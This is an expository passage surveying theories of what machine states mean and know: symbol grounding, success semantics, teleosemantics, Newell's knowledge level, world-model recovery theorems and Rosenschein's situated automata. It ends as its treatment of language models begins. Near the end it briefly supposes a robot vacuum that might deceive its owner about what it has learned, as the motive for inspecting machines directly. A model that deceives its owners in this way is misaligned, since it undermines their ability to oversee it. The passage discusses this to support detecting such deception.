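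Kowalski's stream of inputs gives us a standard for identifying some mistakes. If the agent infers that the kitchen is on fire and the next input reports a smoke machine, it has made a mistake somewhere, though several beliefs could be responsible. But the standard fails when the inputs themselves are in doubt. Suppose a camera system reports Dog(c) whenever it sees a dog, and also whenever it sees a coyote in poor light. We would like to say that it sometimes mistakes coyotes for dogs, but we could equally say that its symbol means *dog, or coyote in poor light*, and that it has never been wrong. Unless a later input conflicts with the report, nothing in the system's reasoning gives us a reason to prefer the first description.

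## Could meaning come from perception, action and success?

The camera system that reports Dog(c) for a coyote can't detect the mistake from its own inferences, but its owner can go outside and look at the animal. Perhaps a symbol gets its meaning from how it connects an agent to things outside the agent.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters leads to more strings, and you never reach what any of them means. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and that a machine that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is how the machine's symbols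 could get a meaning of their own. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) raises the problem for logical approaches in particular, with the question "where is the meaning?" Adding axioms about boxes only relates symbols to other symbols, as adding entries to the dictionary would.

Harnad built on John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism also applies to networks, whereas Harnad's applies only to symbolic systems, and that Harnad hoped networks would be part of the solution. In his proposal, a machine keeps copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. These copies let it tell two inputs apart. To recognise a horse, it must also learn which features distinguish horses from mules, donkeys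 and anything else it might confuse with them. The word "horse" then names the category that these features pick out. Someone who already knows what a horse is can learn the word "foal" from the description "a young horse". Harnad's later *Language Writ Large* (2024) calls learning a word through the senses direct grounding and learning it from a description indirect grounding.

A detector connects a symbol to something other than more symbols, but it doesn't settle what the symbol means. The camera's detector responds to dogs, and also to coyotes in poor light. Course notes from Rutgers University quote a definition by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, by which an expression designates an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. This definition is too broad to exclude coyotes from what the camera's symbol designates. The Stanford Encyclopedia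 of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a "crude causal theory", by which a mental symbol represents whatever causes it. On this theory, if you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat, your concept *cat* applies to the paper, and you are right. A theory of meaning has to distinguish what a symbol represents from the other things that cause it.

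### A robot that turns left

In 1927, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested looking at what a belief makes an animal do. A chicken's refusal to eat certain caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte turned the suggestion into a general theory in 1990, now known as success semantics. Roughly:

A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will satisfy the desires behind them.

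Suppose that an office robot has an internal state L, which is on or off, and that nobody has told us what L means. We watch what the robot does at a junction when L is on:

| What the robot is trying to do | What it does when L is on | When this succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge its battery | Turns left | When the charger is on the left |
| Keep away from the charger, so that another robot can use it | Turns right | When the charger is on the left |
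| Show a visitor where the charger is | Points left | When the charger is on the left |

The movements differ, but they succeed in the same circumstances, so by Whyte's principle L is the belief that the charger is on the left. L isn't the command "turn left", because the robot sometimes turns right. We also can't reinterpret L as being about a ball, as the permutation argument would allow, because reaching a ball won't recharge the battery.

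Whyte's principle also helps with McCarthy's sentence about the closed bridge, which was useful to programs with very different tasks. The principle derives the sentence's truth condition from what its successful uses have in common.

Actions usually depend on several beliefs. If the robot has confused this corridor with the one upstairs, it may miss the charger even though L is correct. Defenders of the theory therefore work out the contents of the beliefs together, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations. L combines with a belief about the corridor in one action and with a belief about the battery in another, and they look for contents that make each action succeed when all the beliefs it depends on are true.

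Unforeseen obstacles are harder to deal with. Suppose a cleaner has unplugged the charger. The robot fails to recharge even though its beliefs are all true. Whyte answers that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief was false. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, objects that people often act without such a belief, because thinking they have a chance is enough. It would not help to define the extra belief as whatever else must be true for the action to succeed, because true beliefs would then guarantee success by definition and we would learn nothing about L.

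The theory also has trouble with degrees of belief. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes Ida, who is 50% confident of p and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if p is false. Her partial belief in p causes an action that succeeds when p is *false*. Defenders reply that the content of her belief depends on what she would do if she believed p fully, but the paper disputes this.

Nanay would keep success semantics only for the states that directly guide our movements. Ramsey also excluded beliefs that people express in words. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that the revised versions still leave the theory's problems unsolved. Even if Nanay is right, the theory would cover something like L but not the belief that 8,051 is not prime.

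We also took the robot's goals as given when we listed them in the first column of the table. Without them, we couldn't tell which actions succeed. So success semantics can explain what beliefs are about only if something else explains what goals are about.

### What a state is for

According to teleological theories, or teleosemantics, the content of a state depends on its function. A thing's function is roughly the effect that selection favoured it for. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so a heart's function is to pump. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. Likewise, a state can have the function of responding to dogs even if it sometimes responds to a coyote. On several of these theories, learning is a kind of selection, so training a network could count as selection too.

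In Fred Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Dretske uses "indicate" strictly. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only if nothing else ever rings it, so it would stop indicating this if squirrels learned to press the button. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it. Suppose that engineers trained the camera on labelled photographs and corrected it whenever it reported a dog in a photograph labelled "coyote". The state Dog(c) then has the function of indicating dogs. If the camera produces Dog(c) in response to a coyote in poor light, it has made a mistake, even if no later input contradicts the report.

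David Papineau's version also supplies the missing account of goals. On his view, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. Suppose that a desire for food and some belief make you go to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Papineau's theory has trouble with desires that nobody has had before, such as the Stanford entry's example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing two carrots for horns. Selection can't have favoured this desire, so its content would have to come from simpler concepts, such as those of trees and carrots.

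But functions don't always settle content. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly, but it also snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it. Jerry Fodor argued that evolution doesn't determine whether this is a mistake. As long as flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, detecting one was as useful as detecting the other. Defenders of teleosemantics often reply that only one of two such properties may have caused the selection, as with pumping and thumping. But in the frog's case both did, because its ancestors caught flies by responding to small, dark, moving things and survived because flies are nutritious.

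Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the frog's visual state. Those systems fed the frog only when there was food where it snapped, so she says the state represents frog food and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. A frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting it. In her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog is right about the pellet. She would count the frog as wrong if brain damage made it snap at an experimenter's hand.

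Millikan's answer has strange consequences in another case. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. After a mutation, some can see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. By Millikan's theory, which she applies consistently here, the state that red causes in a kimu represents fewer snorf in that direction. Yet these kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf carrying a red flag.

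The network that learned to recognise boxes by a company logo raises the same issue. Training favoured its internal state because the state led to the label "box" when there was a box in the photograph, so on Millikan's view the state represents boxes. On Neander's view it represents logos, because those are what the network can detect. Neander's answer is more useful for predicting what the network will do with a plain box, but someone who complains that the network has missed one is judging it by Millikan's standard.

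### Maps that someone keeps correcting

Abram Demski's essay *Teleosemantics!* (2023) brought these ideas to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals and beliefs are. Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately.

Demski had previously thought of beliefs as a map and of the world as the territory. But a map means something only to a reader, and if the reader's beliefs are also maps, they seem to need a reader of their own. A good fit between map and territory can't explain why the map is about the territory and not the other way round, because fit is symmetrical. Demski's explanation is that the map-maker changes the map to fit the territory, not the territory to fit the map. This explanation also allows for large errors. A blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London may have a detailed picture that is entirely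 wrong but still about their surroundings.

Speech is more complicated because liars choose their words for the effect on the listener, not for accuracy. Demski's definition therefore doesn't give their words the ordinary meaning that makes them lies, so Demski recommends distinguishing several kinds of meaning, including what a word is supposed to mean in a community of speakers. These distinctions are useful partly because people who try to detect dishonesty in AI systems need to know what would count as dishonesty.

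Theories based on history also face the Swampman objection. Swampman is a perfect copy of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp. Nothing has selected or trained his brain states, so these theories apparently imply that they represent nothing, even though he can find his way around as well as anyone. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses the reply that his thoughts do have meaning, because we can explain them well by supposing that they are optimised to match the world, just as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by a desire to win. James Diacoumis objected that nothing has in fact optimised Swampman's thoughts. The reply works only if we stop relying on history and let the best explanation of an agent's present behaviour determine what it believes.

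### Working back from behaviour

Newell (1981) had already defined knowledge by its place in such explanations. He proposed describing machines at a "knowledge level", above the level of symbols and programs. At this level, an agent has goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge, and it selects actions to attain its goals. Newell called this the principle of rationality. An agent's knowledge is whatever we have to ascribe to it so that its behaviour follows from this principle. If the office robot turns left whenever it needs to recharge and the charger is on the left, we can say that it knows where the charger is, even if we know nothing about L.

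Newell admitted that this description is "radically incomplete". In passages quoted in the Rutgers University notes, he says that it is good for predicting that people will find their own bedroom, but bad for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will know shortly after someone gives them a new set of axioms. A description by models has the same fault, as the example of 8,051 showed.

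The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a similar approach the intentional stance. To adopt it, we treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett holds that we ascribe contents to make sense of behaviour as rational. The entry questions whether contents also play this role in cognitive science, which tries to explain how creatures perceive and think.

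In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage gave a mathematical version of the idea. If an agent's preferences among actions obey certain axioms, we can find probabilities p and values u such that the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected value:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

The sum covers every state s the world might be in, and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in s. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and the values represent its goals.

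The difficulty is that different beliefs and goals can lead to the same choice. If the robot turns left, it may believe that the charger is on the left and want to reach it, or believe that the charger is on the right and want to avoid it. More observations might help us decide between these. But they can't distinguish between the following two descriptions:

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
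| Probability that the charger is on the left | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of reaching it on the left | 1 | 1.6 |
| Value of reaching it on the right | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected value of turning left | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |
| Expected value of turning right | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

Because the formula uses only the products of probabilities and values, we can change the probabilities, as long as none becomes zero, and adjust the values to compensate. Savage gets a unique answer by assuming that an outcome has the same value to the agent in every state. This assumption may be reasonable for the robot, but we can't check it by watching the robot choose.

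### Getting a world model out of an agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that one may be able to fit beliefs and values even to an agent that acts purely at random, which clearly doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. They avoid the ambiguity between beliefs and goals by giving the agent its goals. The table compares their approach with two better-known ones:

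| Method | What we start with | What we find |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | How the world works, and a goal | What to do |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | How the world works, and what the agent does | The agent's goal |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent's goals, and what it does | How the world works |

By a world model they mean a set of estimated probabilities. (This is not a model in the logical sense.) For any states s and s′ and any action a, the world model estimates the probability p that doing a in s leads to s′. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

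- The world has a finite number of states, its probabilities don't change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions.
- The agent sees the complete state of the world, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- The agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, where n is more than 1. It can also pursue either-or combinations of such sequences.
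- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

From the behaviour of any such agent, one can calculate an estimate p̂ of each probability p, with an error of at most:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101, and about 0.007 when n = 10,001. The estimate gets better as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

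The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky button opens a door 70% of the time. We ask the robot to press it ten times, starting from the closed door each time, and to achieve one of two results: the button works at most r times, or it works more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these. If r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and is the better choice. If r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An optimal robot therefore switches its choice between r = 6 and r = 7, so we can learn from its choices, without looking inside it, that the button works about seven times in ten. A less than optimal robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

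The proof does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even an optimal one. But real agents may not have to meet its assumptions fully. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the recovered world model fell as the trained agents learned to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals.

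*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the complete state, as long as δ is below one half. The extended theorem applies even in a world where every state looks the same. The robot can reach its goal there by moving at random, without knowing that it has succeeded. It still needs the right probabilities for its first choice, because the goals refer to the real states. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, an optimal robot wouldn't need those probabilities, and nobody could recover them from its behaviour.

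*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any realistic agent is competent at every goal. If an agent responds only to the current state and the goal, and is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1 it will fall short of the required success rate on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore tests an agent on one transition at a time, such as from a closed door to an open one. If the agent passes, its behaviour yields an estimate of the transition's probability with an error of roughly 1/n + δ. If it fails, a world model that fits its behaviour must differ from the real world there. The test requires the true probability as an input, so it can only measure what an agent has learned about a world the tester already understands.

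### Does the agent believe it?

Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows or whether it uses the world model to plan. A giant table listing the best action for every possible history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, so we could recover the button's 70% success rate from it, even though no entry contains that number. The rate follows from the table much as the factors of 8,051 follow from the axioms of arithmetic. We may call this information that the table carries, but a belief normally also plays some role in the agent, such as supporting an inference or changing in response to new evidence.

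The theorem also leaves little room for false beliefs. It recovers the world's real probabilities, because the agent's choices must reflect them for it to be so successful. In a variant of the theorem, Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent does well *by the standards of its own world model*. The same procedure then recovers that world model, whether or not it is accurate. This is closer to finding out what the agent believes, but the variant assumes that the agent has a world model, whereas the original theorem proves that it has one.

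Moreover, we can learn from the recovered probabilities how often the button generally works, but not whether the robot believes that the door is open now. In the original theorem, the robot always sees the whole state of the world, so it could hardly be wrong about the door.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the goals already have meanings. If the goal is to reach the charger, the experimenter counts the robot as successful only when it reaches the charger. Richens and colleagues write the goals in linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "next" and "eventually". They write τ ⊨ ψ when the sequence of events τ makes the goal ψ true, using ⊨ as logicians do for truth in an interpretation. The theorem therefore can't replace truth conditions, because it needs them to define success.

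### Do these accounts replace truth conditions?

Success semantics and teleosemantics don't replace truth conditions either. Whyte's principle defines a belief's truth condition. Papineau says in *Teleosemantics* that all representations have truth conditions, which divide the possibilities into those that verify the representation and those that don't. Hintikka described beliefs by a very similar division of possible worlds, but didn't explain why a particular agent's belief divides them as it does. Whyte would explain it by the success of the agent's actions, and Millikan by the history of the systems that use the belief. Their theories therefore compete with Nilsson's appeal to the designer's intentions, but are compatible with his use of truth conditions to state what a machine believes.

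They don't always need full interpretations, though. The robot's state L contains no names or predicates, so we only need to say in which possible worlds L is true. Names, predicates and rules for combining them become useful when an agent, like the person with the carrots, can put familiar concepts together in new ways.

For some agents, even a set of possible worlds may be too precise. The set for the frog's visual state must either include or exclude a world in which the only thing flying past is a lead pellet. If the frog's history doesn't determine which, either set would make the frog's state look more definite than it is. We could instead use both sets and say that the state fits each equally well.

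## Can a machine know things without storing any sentences?

The office robot's state L contains no names or predicates, but it can still carry the information that the charger is on the left. In the mid-1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling at SRI International developed a theory of knowledge for machines with states like L. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) complained that AI had a very limited idea of what it means for a machine to know something. On the usual view, which he called the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. In his alternative, the situated-automata approach, what a machine knows depends on how its state correlates with the state of its environment.

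### One bit and a door

Imagine a machine whose entire memory is one bit, which a sensor on a door sets afresh every second. The definition of knowledge is:

A machine knows p in world state s if and only if p is true in every possible world state where the machine has the same internal state as in s.

Suppose that the sensor sometimes misses an open door but never reports a closed door as open. The table compares it with a sensor that can also give a false alarm:

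| Door | Bit | Possible without false alarms? | Possible with false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Open | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Closed | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Closed | 1 | No | Yes |

Without false alarms, the door is open in the only possible state where the bit is 1, so a machine with a 1 in memory knows that the door is open. A machine with a 0 doesn't know whether the door is open. If a passing lorry could shake the sensor and set the bit to 1 while the door is closed, the last row becomes possible. A machine with a 1 then no longer knows that the door is open, even on days when no lorry passes and the bit is right.

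The definition has the same form as Hintikka's, but it isn't circular, because an engineer can check which internal state the machine would be in without first knowing what the machine knows. The definition also doesn't depend on the designer's intentions. The bit carries information about the door because of how the sensor works, even if the designer meant it to report something else. And the machine has no names, so we can't reinterpret them as we did when we swapped the box and the ball.

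Model theory still has a part in this account, but it applies to the theorist's language. Rosenschein uses logic as a metalanguage, a language for talking about the machine. The theorist's sentence "The machine knows that the door is open" has a truth condition that refers to possible worlds, but the machine doesn't need to store that sentence or any other.

A paper of Rosenschein's from 1989, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) reprint in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, starts without even the theorist's sentences. It treats a proposition as the set of pairs (w, t) such that the proposition holds in world w at time t. If a memory location a has the value v, the meaning of that value is:

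M(v) = {(w, t) : location a has the value v in world w at time t}

The location carries the information that φ if M(v) is a subset of φ. Formulas are useful when a designer wants to write down part of such a set. In one of Rosenschein's examples, a location stores a number n to represent that Fred is at least n years old. If n is 20, the location carries the information that Fred is at least 20, at least 19, old enough to vote, and so on without end. Rosenschein points out that this causes no difficulty, because the machine doesn't have to store these conclusions separately.

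### From a specification to a circuit

Rosenschein wanted to keep the clear semantics that logic gives designers, but he objected that deriving facts from a database and keeping it consistent with a changing world often takes too much computation for a robot that has to react continuously. He and Kaelbling therefore moved the deduction to the design stage.

They began with the hardware. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, treat each component of a circuit, down to single gates and delays, as an agent with its own knowledge, and work out how information flows between them. They also introduced Rex, a language for describing such circuits. Rosenschein later built a compiler called Ruler on top of it, which produces the circuit from a description of the environment. Wooldridge (1994), in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes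 an example of Kaelbling's in which the programmer gives Ruler these statements:

- Whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining.
- Whenever it is raining, the ground is wet.
- If the ground is wet, it stays wet until the sun comes out.
- Required: if the output bit is on, the ground is wet.

If the machine also has an input bit that is on whenever the sun is out, this circuit meets the requirement:

wet now = rain OR (wet a moment ago AND NOT sun)

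The circuit needs three gates and a delay that holds the previous value. It contains none of the four statements. Kaelbling writes that all the declarative knowledge "has been reduced to a very simple circuit".

We can check that the output bit is never wrong. At the start it is off, and we can infer nothing about the ground from an off bit, so it can't be wrong. If the bit is on later, either the rain bit is on or the output bit was on a moment ago and the sun isn't out. In the first case, it is raining, so the ground is wet. In the second, if the output bit was right a moment ago, the ground was wet then and is still wet now. So the bit is right at the start, and if it is right at one moment, it is right at the next.

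Rosenschein's general proof works the same way. Let S(φ) be the strongest condition that must hold one moment after φ holds. If the input means φ and the memory means ψ, the compiler makes the memory's next state represent as much of S(φ ∩ ψ) as that memory can express. As long as the inputs and the initial state are accurate, the memory stays accurate.

The finished circuit updates its memory in a fixed time because the compiler has already searched for proofs. If the programmer stops the compiler early, the resulting circuit is still correct, though it may carry less information than it could have. This is an advantage over QA3, the theorem-proving program that often ran out of time and produced nothing. However, the compiler's task can be undecidable in an unrestricted logic, so Ruler accepts only statements in a simple form resembling the programming language Prolog. Rosenschein reports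 that it handled several small examples, such as tracking objects, but that programmers could still write specifications that took unacceptably long to compile.

The proof also depends on the programmer's statements being true. Suppose a strong wind dries the ground while the sky is overcast. The output bit stays on, so by the definition the machine didn't know that the ground was wet even when it was, despite the proof. Nilsson wanted the machine's sentences to express the designer's best guess about the world. With Ruler, the designer also has to guess, but the guess goes into the compiler rather than the machine.

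Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, define goals in terms of information too. A state has the goal p if it carries the information that p would bring about N, a fixed top-level goal that they call Nirvana:

G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)

If N is the condition that the robot finds food, and the robot's state guarantees that there is a sandwich in the right-hand drawer, then opening that drawer is one of its goals. Any impossible condition also counts as a goal, because it implies everything, but Kaelbling and Rosenschein say they are interested only in the non-trivial goals. The definition explains how a robot can have subgoals without storing sentences about them, but somebody still has to supply N.

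### Several machines at once

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, use the same definition for systems with many components. Each component has a local state. Together with the state of the environment, the local states make up a global state. A run is one complete way the system could develop over time, and the system itself is a set of runs. Component i knows φ at time m of run r if φ is true at every point, in any run, at which i has the same local state:

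r, m ⊨ Kᵢφ if and only if r′, m′ ⊨ φ for every r′, m′ at which i has the same local state

Knowledge in this sense satisfies the axioms of a logic called S5. Whatever a component knows is true, and it knows everything that follows from what it knows. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it, and if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. Philosophers dispute some of these principles for people, but they hold even for the one-bit machine. When its bit is 0, the machine doesn't know that the door is open. That is true in every state where the bit is 0, so by the definition the machine also knows that it doesn't know. It has no circuit for examining itself and can't report its ignorance. Fagin and colleagues call this kind of knowledge "external" because designers use it to reason about a system, and the system can't use it to answer questions.

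They also show how much it depends on the rest of the system. Take two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p. Could Alice be in the following state? She doesn't know whether p is true, but she knows that one of these is the case:

- p is true and Bob knows it.
- p is false and Bob doesn't know that it is false.

The axioms of S5 allow this. But suppose the robots observe the world separately, never forget anything and can always exchange messages afterwards. If p were false, neither would know it. Bob could then tell Alice that he doesn't know p, and she would conclude that p is false. By talking, they would have discovered something that their observations didn't settle, which is impossible under these assumptions. So p must be true. The same argument works in every state where Alice has the same information, so she knows p, which contradicts our assumption that she doesn't.

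Now let p be "the line between Alice and Bob is working". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so he knows the line works. Alice doesn't know whether her message arrived, but she knows that if the line is down, Bob can't tell whether it is broken or she hasn't written. She is in the state that seemed impossible. The earlier argument fails because, if p were false, Bob's message could never reach her.

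We therefore can't tell what Alice knows from her memory alone. We also need to know which runs are possible, and this depends partly on what the agents do. Kaelbling and Rosenschein make a similar point about a single agent. If a robot never leaves the ground floor, for example, a signal that means "corridor" in other robots carries the information "ground-floor corridor" in this one.

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi later worked with Yoram Moses on knowledge-based programs, which have instructions such as "if you know that the door is open, close it". Such programs are hard to implement because what the agents know depends on how they behave, which the designer is still trying to determine. Birnbaum's logicists feared much the same circularity. In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, Huang and van der Meyden (2016) reduce a variant of the problem to a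 series of checks, each testing whether an approximate system satisfies a formula.

### Making room for mistakes

A machine can't know something false, so the definition can't attribute mistaken beliefs to it. If a lorry shakes the sensor and sets the door bit, we want to say that the machine wrongly takes the door to be open. But by the definition, it knows only that either the door is open or something has shaken the sensor, which is true. Since almost any real sensor can fail, real machines would know very little about doors.

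One remedy is to replace certainty with probability. Suppose that the sensor always detects an open door and gives a false alarm in 1% of the moments when the door is closed. If the door is open 10% of the time, the probability that it is open when the bit is 1 is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

We could say that the machine believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.9 given its state. It then believes that the door is open, and is sometimes wrong. But if the door is open only 0.1% of the time, the same bit from the same sensor gives a probability of about 0.09, so it isn't a belief that the door is open. The machine's beliefs therefore depend on how often people use the door.

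Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, developed a probabilistic version of the theory and found that it complicates design. In the original theory, if one component carries the information that p and another the information that q, the two together carry the information that p and q, so engineers can design them separately. Probabilities don't combine like this. For example, a technician who tests the sensor might set the bit and also turn on a maintenance light. Given only that the bit is set, the door is probably open, but it probably isn't if the light is also on. To address this, Rosenschein and Irani had the designer state limits within which a probability must stay when the machine takes more of its own state into account.

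A threshold also lets a machine believe each of several claims without believing that they are all true. If a machine monitors 100 independent doors and each is open with a probability of 0.99, it believes of each door that it is open. But the probability that all of them are open is only about 0.37, so it doesn't believe that they are all open. This is a plausible result for an agent that allows for errors.

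Another remedy is to say that the machine believes p if p is true in every *normal* world state in which the machine has the same internal state. If lorries shaking the sensor are abnormal, a machine with a 1 in memory believes that the door is open, and this belief is false when a lorry has set the bit.

This definition fails if the machine enters a state that it never enters under normal conditions. Suppose two sensors on the same door always agree when they work, and one day they disagree. No normal world state matches the machine's memory, so the machine counts as believing everything, like the machine with two contradictory camera reports. We can avoid this as circumscription did, by using only the least abnormal world states that match the memory. The door is open in some of these states and closed in others, so the machine counts as having no belief about whether it is open.

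We still have to say what counts as normal. If lorries pass every few minutes, shaking is statistically normal, and the bit means "the door is open or a lorry is passing". If we say that the sensor was *for* detecting open doors, we are relying on its function, as teleological theories do, and the correlation alone no longer determines what the machine believes.

### Information that nothing uses

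Neither remedy excludes a bit that no other part of the machine reads. If we cut the bit's wire to the rest of the machine, as the technician did with the painting robot's memory, the bit still tracks the door. Rosenschein intended other parts of a machine to use such information to guide its actions, but his definition of information doesn't require them to.

The definition also implies that the door can know about the sensor. If the sensor works perfectly, the bit is 1 in every possible state in which the door is open, so the open door "knows" that the bit is 1. Dretske (1983) can exclude this case in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* because he requires that the information a state carries also produce the state, and the bit's value doesn't produce the door's position. But his requirement doesn't exclude the bit with the cut wire, which still gets its value from the door.

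Information can also be spread out so that the machine can't access it. Suppose one part of a machine stores a random bit, and another stores the reading of a perfect door sensor, reversed whenever the random bit is 1. Neither part alone carries any information about the door, but together they determine whether it is open, so the machine as a whole knows this even if no wire connects the parts. The machine is also logically omniscient, so it counts as knowing that 8,051 isn't prime. Fagin and colleagues can accept this because they are describing information for a designer, but it's an odd account of what the machine itself believes.

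In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on an AI safety forum, Alex Flint asks what it means, physically, for knowledge to build up in some region of space. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology. Its owner would want to know this before the robot acted on it. Asking the robot questions or offering it bets wouldn't be reliable if it might be deceiving its owner, so Flint wants a definition of knowledge that we can apply by looking inside the machine.

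The simplest proposal is that a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings. Flint rejects this because a computer can store a map of a coastline as a sequence of zeros and ones, which looks nothing like the coastline.

A better proposal uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. If H is the average number of yes-or-no questions we need to identify a state, the mutual information between X and Y is:

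I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

If a door is open half the time and a bit in the machine always matches its state, the mutual information between the two is one bit. If the sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of the moments when the door is closed, the mutual information falls only to about 0.96 bits. By Rosenschein's definition, those false alarms would mean the machine never knows the door is open, so mutual information suits imperfect sensors better.

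But Flint objects that information is almost everywhere. Light that has bounced off people strikes a rock and changes the state of some of its electrons, so over time the rock acquires a great deal of information about human affairs. Flint also considers counting only the information in a system's digital states, its zeros and ones, which excludes the rock. But a video camera that records constantly would then gain much more knowledge than a person, although the person understands events and acts on them far better.

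A reader, duck_master, accepts the result about the rock, arguing that someone who examined it atom by atom for long enough could learn about human affairs, so at that level of description it does contain the knowledge. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help the owner of the vacuum cleaner. Flint would worry much less about a machine that had only recorded videos of people than about one that had worked out how people think, even if the videos contained all the data needed to do so. Rosenschein's definition doesn't distinguish between these machines either, because it counts everything that follows from the recordings as knowledge.

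The obvious addition is a requirement that knowledge be used. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint rejects one such proposal, that a region gains knowledge when an entity's actions become better adapted to its particular environment. A ship's crew may chart a coastline and then go down in a storm before anyone uses the chart. The crew seem to have gained knowledge that was lost with them, but the proposal implies that they never had any. Flint adds that the storm may have made the loss certain from the start, so we can't reply that the ship might have survived.

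We can reply that a state only has to be usable, whether or not it is ever used. A fire extinguisher that sinks with the ship could have put out a fire, even if the storm was certain. Likewise, the crew could have steered by their chart if they had needed to while they were still afloat. Then a state counts as knowledge only if the agent's own mechanisms could draw on it when some goal made it relevant. The crew's chart meets this condition, but the bit with the cut wire and the marks in the rock don't. Flint similarly asks for something both informative and ready for action.

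How ready it must be is a matter of degree. In principle, the vacuum cleaner might extract a theory of psychology from its videos in a second, in a year or never. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Semantic information and the network theory of account* that information becomes knowledge only when it belongs to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it. A machine with a single bit could hardly meet this demanding condition, because it can't answer why the door is open, or anything else. A weaker condition would be enough to explain why the machine rings a bell when the door opens.

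Rosenschein's definition can be combined with a requirement of use. The set of worlds in which the machine has a certain internal state gives the information it carries, and the wiring determines how much of that information the machine can act on. In the machine with the random bit, an engineer could connect the two parts through one more gate. The machine as a whole would carry no more information about the door, but it could now ring the bell.

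## How can one say what a trained language model believes?

Rosenschein's machines stored no sentences, but engineers specified what their circuits had to do. Nobody does this in detail for a language model, a network trained to predict text. Given "New Orleans is in", the network converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, which change the numbers and move information from earlier words to later ones. It then gives every possible next word a probability, which should be high for "Louisiana". During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, to make the word that came next in the training text more probable. Further training favours answers that people rate highly.

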